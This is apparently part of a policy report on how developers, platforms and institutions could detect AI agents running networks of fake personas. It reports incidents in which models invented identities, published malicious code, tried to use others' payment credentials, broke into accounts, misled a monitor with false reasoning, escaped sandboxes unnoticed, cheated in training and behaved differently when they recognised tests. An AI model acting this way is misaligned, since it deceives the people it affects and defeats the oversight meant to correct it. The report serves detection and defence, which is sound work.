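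| Superhuman skill would be enough | AI's lead over the best human persuaders and negotiators keeps growing, even with targets who have good reasons to resist | The lead stops growing while models keep improving at other work |
| Institutions limit what intelligence can gain | AI doesn't clearly beat expert teams at political forecasting or at persuading people against their own interests | A large and repeatable AI lead in either |
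| Present risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited | Newer models get further in tests of covert action, and the risk rises unless safeguards improve | Much more capable models keep failing at the same steps |

The persuasion contest with elite debaters comes closest to testing the first two positions. The AI models won mostly by writing more and faster, so their win supports the first position only weakly. Participants also had nothing to lose by changing an opinion. Giving away part of a £1 bonus was slightly against their financial interest, but many people would gladly support the charity.

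A better test would use experienced officials, a realistic decision that took several weeks, and a reward for deciding well. Some officials would hear from AI systems posing as outside experts, and others from human lobbyists with the same aim and the same facts. All the officials would agree to take part knowing that some of their contacts might be fake. That warning would make them more suspicious, so if the AI systems were still clearly more persuasive than the lobbyists, the result would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If they weren't, the result would be harder to interpret, because real officials often get no such warning.

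## What warning signs could AI developers monitor?

AI developers can look for signs of a persona network during testing, during deployment, and in reports from outsiders who encounter its personas. Every sign also has an innocent explanation. Software companies invent test users, agents open accounts to download files, and real retired engineers write long letters to regulators. The strongest evidence is usually a combination of signs, such as an account that nobody requested and that stays active after the task ends.

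### Signs during testing

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a person or organisation | The task calls for fiction, role-play or dummy accounts | Whether outsiders would take the identity for real, and whether the model tells its user about it |
| It acquires money, accounts or computing power | The task needs them | Whether it gets more than the task needs, or keeps it afterwards |
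| It is unusually persuasive | Tutors and health advisers need the same skill | Whether it manipulates people when nobody has asked it to |
| It cheats to score well in training | A flaw in the scoring rewards cheating | Whether the habit continues in new tasks after developers fix the flaw |

The second sign is hard to judge even in an extreme case. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy the number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, then found a free email service instead. Anthropic found no goal beyond the hacking exercise it had set the model, even though an AI system looking for money to set up an account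 looks like power-seeking. It would have been more worrying if the model had kept looking for money once it had the address.

Persuasive skill is the weakest of the four signs, because it shows only what a model could do. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) as well as how well they work (efficacy). A developer could track the rate of unrequested manipulation from one model to the next.

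Cheating in training may be the earliest warning sign. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). This result comes from one model in one scenario, but it suggests that developers should treat cheating on training tasks as a possible sign of wider misconduct.

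Tests can miss whatever their designers didn't think of. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as the PyPI attack. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but its results count fake identities together with other severe harms, such as planting malicious files and breaking into other systems. A developer worried about fake identities would need to count them separately.

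### Signs in everyday use

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens an account nobody asked for | A website requires registration before it shows a document | Whether the account is in the customer's name, and whether the agent returns to it later |
| It contacts outsiders or spends money without explanation | The customer gave it a broad task, such as finding suppliers | Whether the customer can match each message and payment to that task |
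| It leaves notes for other agents | Agents often hand over unfinished work this way | Whether the notes stay in the project's own files, and whether they pass on work or a false identity |
| Unrelated sessions behave alike | Copies of one model write alike, and customers share popular instructions | Whether the sessions share details that have no common source, such as the same invented engineer |

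The customer can often judge the first two better than the developer can. In the electricity example, the developer would have seen competent letters about grid safety, much like those that real campaign groups write with AI. The trading firm's managers would have known at once that they had no reason to correspond with a lawyer for a consumers' group. Agent products could regularly give each customer a list of the accounts the agent opened, the outsiders it contacted and the money it spent, which a manager could check in minutes.

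Agents often leave notes for one another, so a developer that treated every note as suspicious would mostly flag ordinary work. The notes in AISI's July incident were suspicious by both criteria in the table because they were public and offered other agents the use of its accounts.

Only the developer can compare sessions across customers. Such comparisons may be the best way to find a persona network that spans many short sessions, because two unrelated companies shouldn't both be sending letters from the same fictional person. But many businesses would object to having their confidential work searched for names that appear in another customer's. A developer could reduce the intrusion by comparing only outward-facing details, such as the names and addresses that agents use with strangers.

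### Signs that outsiders notice

| Who notices | Sign | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform | Several accounts keep supporting one another | Members of a real club or union do the same | Registration and login records |
| A bank | A new organisation receives money but has no visible staff | Many small charities look like this | Whether its officers can explain its work and decisions themselves |
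| A cloud provider | A little-known customer runs an AI model day and night | A small research firm may need to | Whether a named person can account for the work |
| The person approached | A helpful contact never agrees to meet | Illness, distance or shyness | Whether former colleagues outside the contact's own circle remember them |

People who receive the messages know useful things that no developer does. A regulator's staff, for example, may know everyone who ran the grid in the 1990s. In the July incident, an outside programmer gave the public warning about the agent's code. But an official who doubts a letter can't tell which company's model wrote it, if any did, so she wouldn't know which developer to warn.

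### Three days in July

An incident at AISI shows how long unsanctioned activity can go unnoticed when nobody is watching for these signs. The activity began on 25 July 2026, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days later. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes of the alarm, so almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem.

The alert concerned data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Investigators learned about the invented people only when they read what the agent had done. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for that evaluation, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

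AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI published on 1 October, reports that AISI was able to resume most of the work after it tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. These changes suit a test that lasts a few days, but a company whose agents email customers all year can't cut off the internet, so its monitors have to judge the content of the messages.

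### When a model's explanation misleads the monitor

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of trouble. Training usually rewards the final result without directly grading the reasoning. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, the reasoning may therefore reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

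A monitor can perform worse when it can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested part of its offline monitoring, which reviews work after the fact, on the record of Mythos 5's PyPI attack. With access to the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was using a simulated internet, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, treated this claim as true and classified the attack as permitted.

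A persona campaign could mislead a monitor in the same way. Suppose the trading system wrote that the retired engineer was a character in a communications exercise. A monitor with only this account would have little reason to object. It would need independent information, such as whether the firm had ever ordered such an exercise. Given Järviniemi and colleagues' finding about motivated reasoning, the problem extends beyond deliberate lies, since a model may write a false justification without planning to fool its monitor.

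Removing the reasoning would cause the monitor to miss other cases. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts. The monitor caught this largely because the model noticed and described the harm it had done. The same monitor didn't flag the actions, perhaps because nothing in them made the harm obvious. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any case where the results differ sharply, as they did for the PyPI attack.

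Monitors may also have less reasoning to read in future. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In a study published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, gives the main measurements:

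- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.
- Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

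The 45% figure measures capability, because AISI had asked the models to try to escape. The version of Mythos 5.2 it tested also had its safeguards switched off. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

That last result is encouraging for detecting a long campaign. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning. An AI system should need a lot of reasoning to keep several characters consistent for a year, choose officials and plan around a consultation, but not to write one letter in an engineer's name. A monitor is therefore more likely to catch the planning than the individual messages.

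### Tests that models recognise

In 96% of its runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Neo Research in which Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated.

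A model can notice that it is being tested without hiding anything. This evaluation awareness becomes a problem only when it changes what the model does. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, adds that more capable models are likely to be better at concealing this awareness, which would make the problem harder to detect.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 in its automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of them, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

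In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experimenter calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single environment. If it holds up, a developer that relied on obvious tests could have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

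Tests for hidden personas are especially prone to this problem because they need convincing simulated people. A simulated computer network can be quite realistic, but a test of whether a model would befriend an official needs a simulated official who writes like a person for weeks. Anthropic uses AI to write its simulated people's messages, and notes that they can read that way. A model that behaved well in such a test might only have recognised that the person was simulated. For this threat, developers should therefore give more weight to what agents do in real work than to a good test score.

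### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Monitoring real work is difficult because serious misconduct is extremely rare compared with everything else an AI system does. A search that Anthropic described in September 2026 illustrates this. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three incidents but left out some tests that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the fourth incident dated from January but the company didn't find it until August.

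Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its evaluations, training and other internal work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Only about one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts was one of the four incidents, if each incident counts once. The other flags weren't exactly mistakes, since the first scan looked for internet access rather than misconduct, but anyone searching for misconduct would have had to review them. Spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have taken one person about 767,000 hours, or 426 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. That estimate is optimistic, because each of the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

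The table shows what would happen if a monitor checked all 481 million transcripts and caught all four incidents, depending on how often it wrongly flagged a harmless transcript.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a given alarm is real | Human review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 223 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 481,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 22 years |
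| 1 in 10,000 | 48,100 | 1 in 12,000 | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 481 | 1 in 121 | About a week |

Even if a monitor were right 99.9% of the time, its reviewers would see 120,000 harmless transcripts for every real incident, and they would probably stop paying attention long before they reached one. Making a monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but tends to make it miss more cases. AISI revised its monitor for detecting cheating in its own evaluations several times to cut false alarms, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

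A persona network should be easier to find than a single bad run because it leaves traces in many sessions. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and 2% of sessions in a hidden campaign. Over 1,000 sessions, an innocent agent would trigger about one flag and the campaign about 20. If the developer investigated only agents with at least ten flags, it would catch the campaign more than 99% of the time. An innocent agent would reach ten by chance in about one in nine million cases.

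False alarms aren't independent, which weakens this calculation. A public relations firm that drafts letters for its clients would trigger the same false alarm every day and soon pass any threshold. A reviewer who knew the firm's business could dismiss all of those alarms together, but someone would first have to collect that information.

Anthropic's search method also wouldn't transfer easily to customers' agents. Anthropic first scanned for internet access, which was a useful clue because the tests were supposed to have none. Most customers' agents that send emails or order supplies are online with permission, so the same scan would flag nearly all of them.

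### What the safety frameworks require

Many AI companies publish policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. Most cover manipulation as something that people do with AI, and cover misaligned AI separately. An AI system that manipulates people for its own ends doesn't fit neatly into either category.

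Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) places harmful manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" using a model, rather than under misalignment. It sets a critical capability level for manipulation, which is a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company calls this threshold exploratory. A separate section covers misalignment and the ability to do AI research, and includes a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

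How the framework classifies a danger affects when Google DeepMind must apply safeguards. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company requires safeguards on its use only before releasing it externally. For misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk use by its own staff. A model that was highly manipulative but not yet notable for stealth or research ability could therefore work inside the company without triggering either requirement, although the company might still apply some safeguards.

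The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped that category. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Those investigations have produced much of the public evidence on human propagandists, but they start from customers' accounts, and an agent acting on its own inside an honest customer's account would look quite different from a human propagandist.

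The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to covering the threat. The July 2025 version names four risks that signatories must assess for the most advanced models, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its description of manipulation includes influencing high-stakes decision-makers who don't realise they are being influenced. It also tells companies to consider whether a model tends to deceive people, seek power or collude with other AI systems. A company could combine these provisions and test whether a model would run a network of personas on its own initiative. But the Code doesn't describe that scenario, so a company could also test for manipulation and loss of control separately and never consider it.

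| Framework | Version | Where manipulation appears | Does it cover an AI manipulating for its own ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | Misuse by people | Not explicitly |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Outside the framework | No, though it lists related subjects for research, such as undermining safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | One of four named risks | Yes, if a company combines it with loss of control |
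| Anthropic's risk reports | August 2026 | Influence on major governments | Partly, but without false identities |

Anthropic's February report put sabotage by its own models first among the dangers of autonomous AI. Its scenario of a model steering government decisions is the only detailed case of this kind in the four frameworks. But the safeguards it assesses wouldn't necessarily help an official who was writing to a model and believed it was an engineer.

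These gaps would all be fairly easy to close. A company could add a test that gives an agent a long, ordinary task that a particular person can obstruct, and report how often the agent invents a person to help it. The test would fit under either manipulation or misalignment, and the choice of heading would matter less than running it.

### Beyond the developer's view

All of this monitoring works only on the developer's own systems. If a copy of a model runs on hardware that someone else controls, the developer can't see its actions or reasoning and has no account to close. The same is true of open models, which powered most of the agent-run campaigns of 2026. In these cases, detection depends on the companies and people the personas have to deal with.

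Platforms and banks each see only part of a network. A platform can compare when accounts post, what they share and how they registered, but it can't see a private email to a regulator. A bank can see where the money goes but not what the personas claim to be. After the July incident, AISI had the agent's full record, and GitHub controlled the accounts the agent had used. AISI told GitHub what had happened, and they worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. On its own, GitHub would have seen some suspicious accounts without knowing that an AI system in a government test had created them.

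A shared channel for incident reports could make that kind of cooperation routine. An official who doubted a letter could report it there, and the sender's details would go to AI companies, platforms and banks to check against their own records. The EU Code already requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports generally follow serious harm, and a persona network could operate for years before causing any.

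Sharing suspicions about named people could also harm people who are wrongly suspected. If a platform wrongly labelled 0.1% of its 100 million real users as fake, 100,000 people would be affected, and a shared list could spread the error to their banks. A retired engineer might be flagged because he dislikes video calls, and regulators might then ignore his letters. Any such system would need a quick way for people to challenge reports, and an expiry date for reports that nobody confirms.

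Proof of personhood would let people show websites that they are real. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe "personhood credentials" that could do this without revealing who someone is. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already received a credential, then puts a digital one on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential. The website can then limit each person to one account without receiving their name. Because each site receives a different code, two sites can't compare records to follow the same person.

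This would make a persona network harder to build. Passing a platform's phone check costs a few cents to a few dollars, whereas forty fake supporters would require forty real people willing to lend their credentials. Some people would agree to this, as North Korean workers already pay Americans to appear on camera for them, and a credential can't show who writes the messages after registration. But each additional lender is another person who might reveal the network.

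How much privacy people lose depends heavily on how the issuer checks that applicants are unique. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data temporarily, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. If iris data is stolen, people can't replace their irises as they would a password. Checking government documents instead avoids the scans, but it excludes people who have no papers and gives the state more power over who can speak online.

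In 2007 South Korea began requiring users of large websites to verify their real identities before posting, a cruder approach that lacked the protections Adler and colleagues propose. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from a company that ran two of the country's most popular sites, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck down the rule as a violation of free speech.

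Institutions could avoid much of this downside by asking for proof only when they need to count people. A regulator can check the engineering in a technical objection without knowing who wrote it, so it could keep accepting anonymous evidence. If it wants to know how many consumers object, it could count only those who prove they are separate people.
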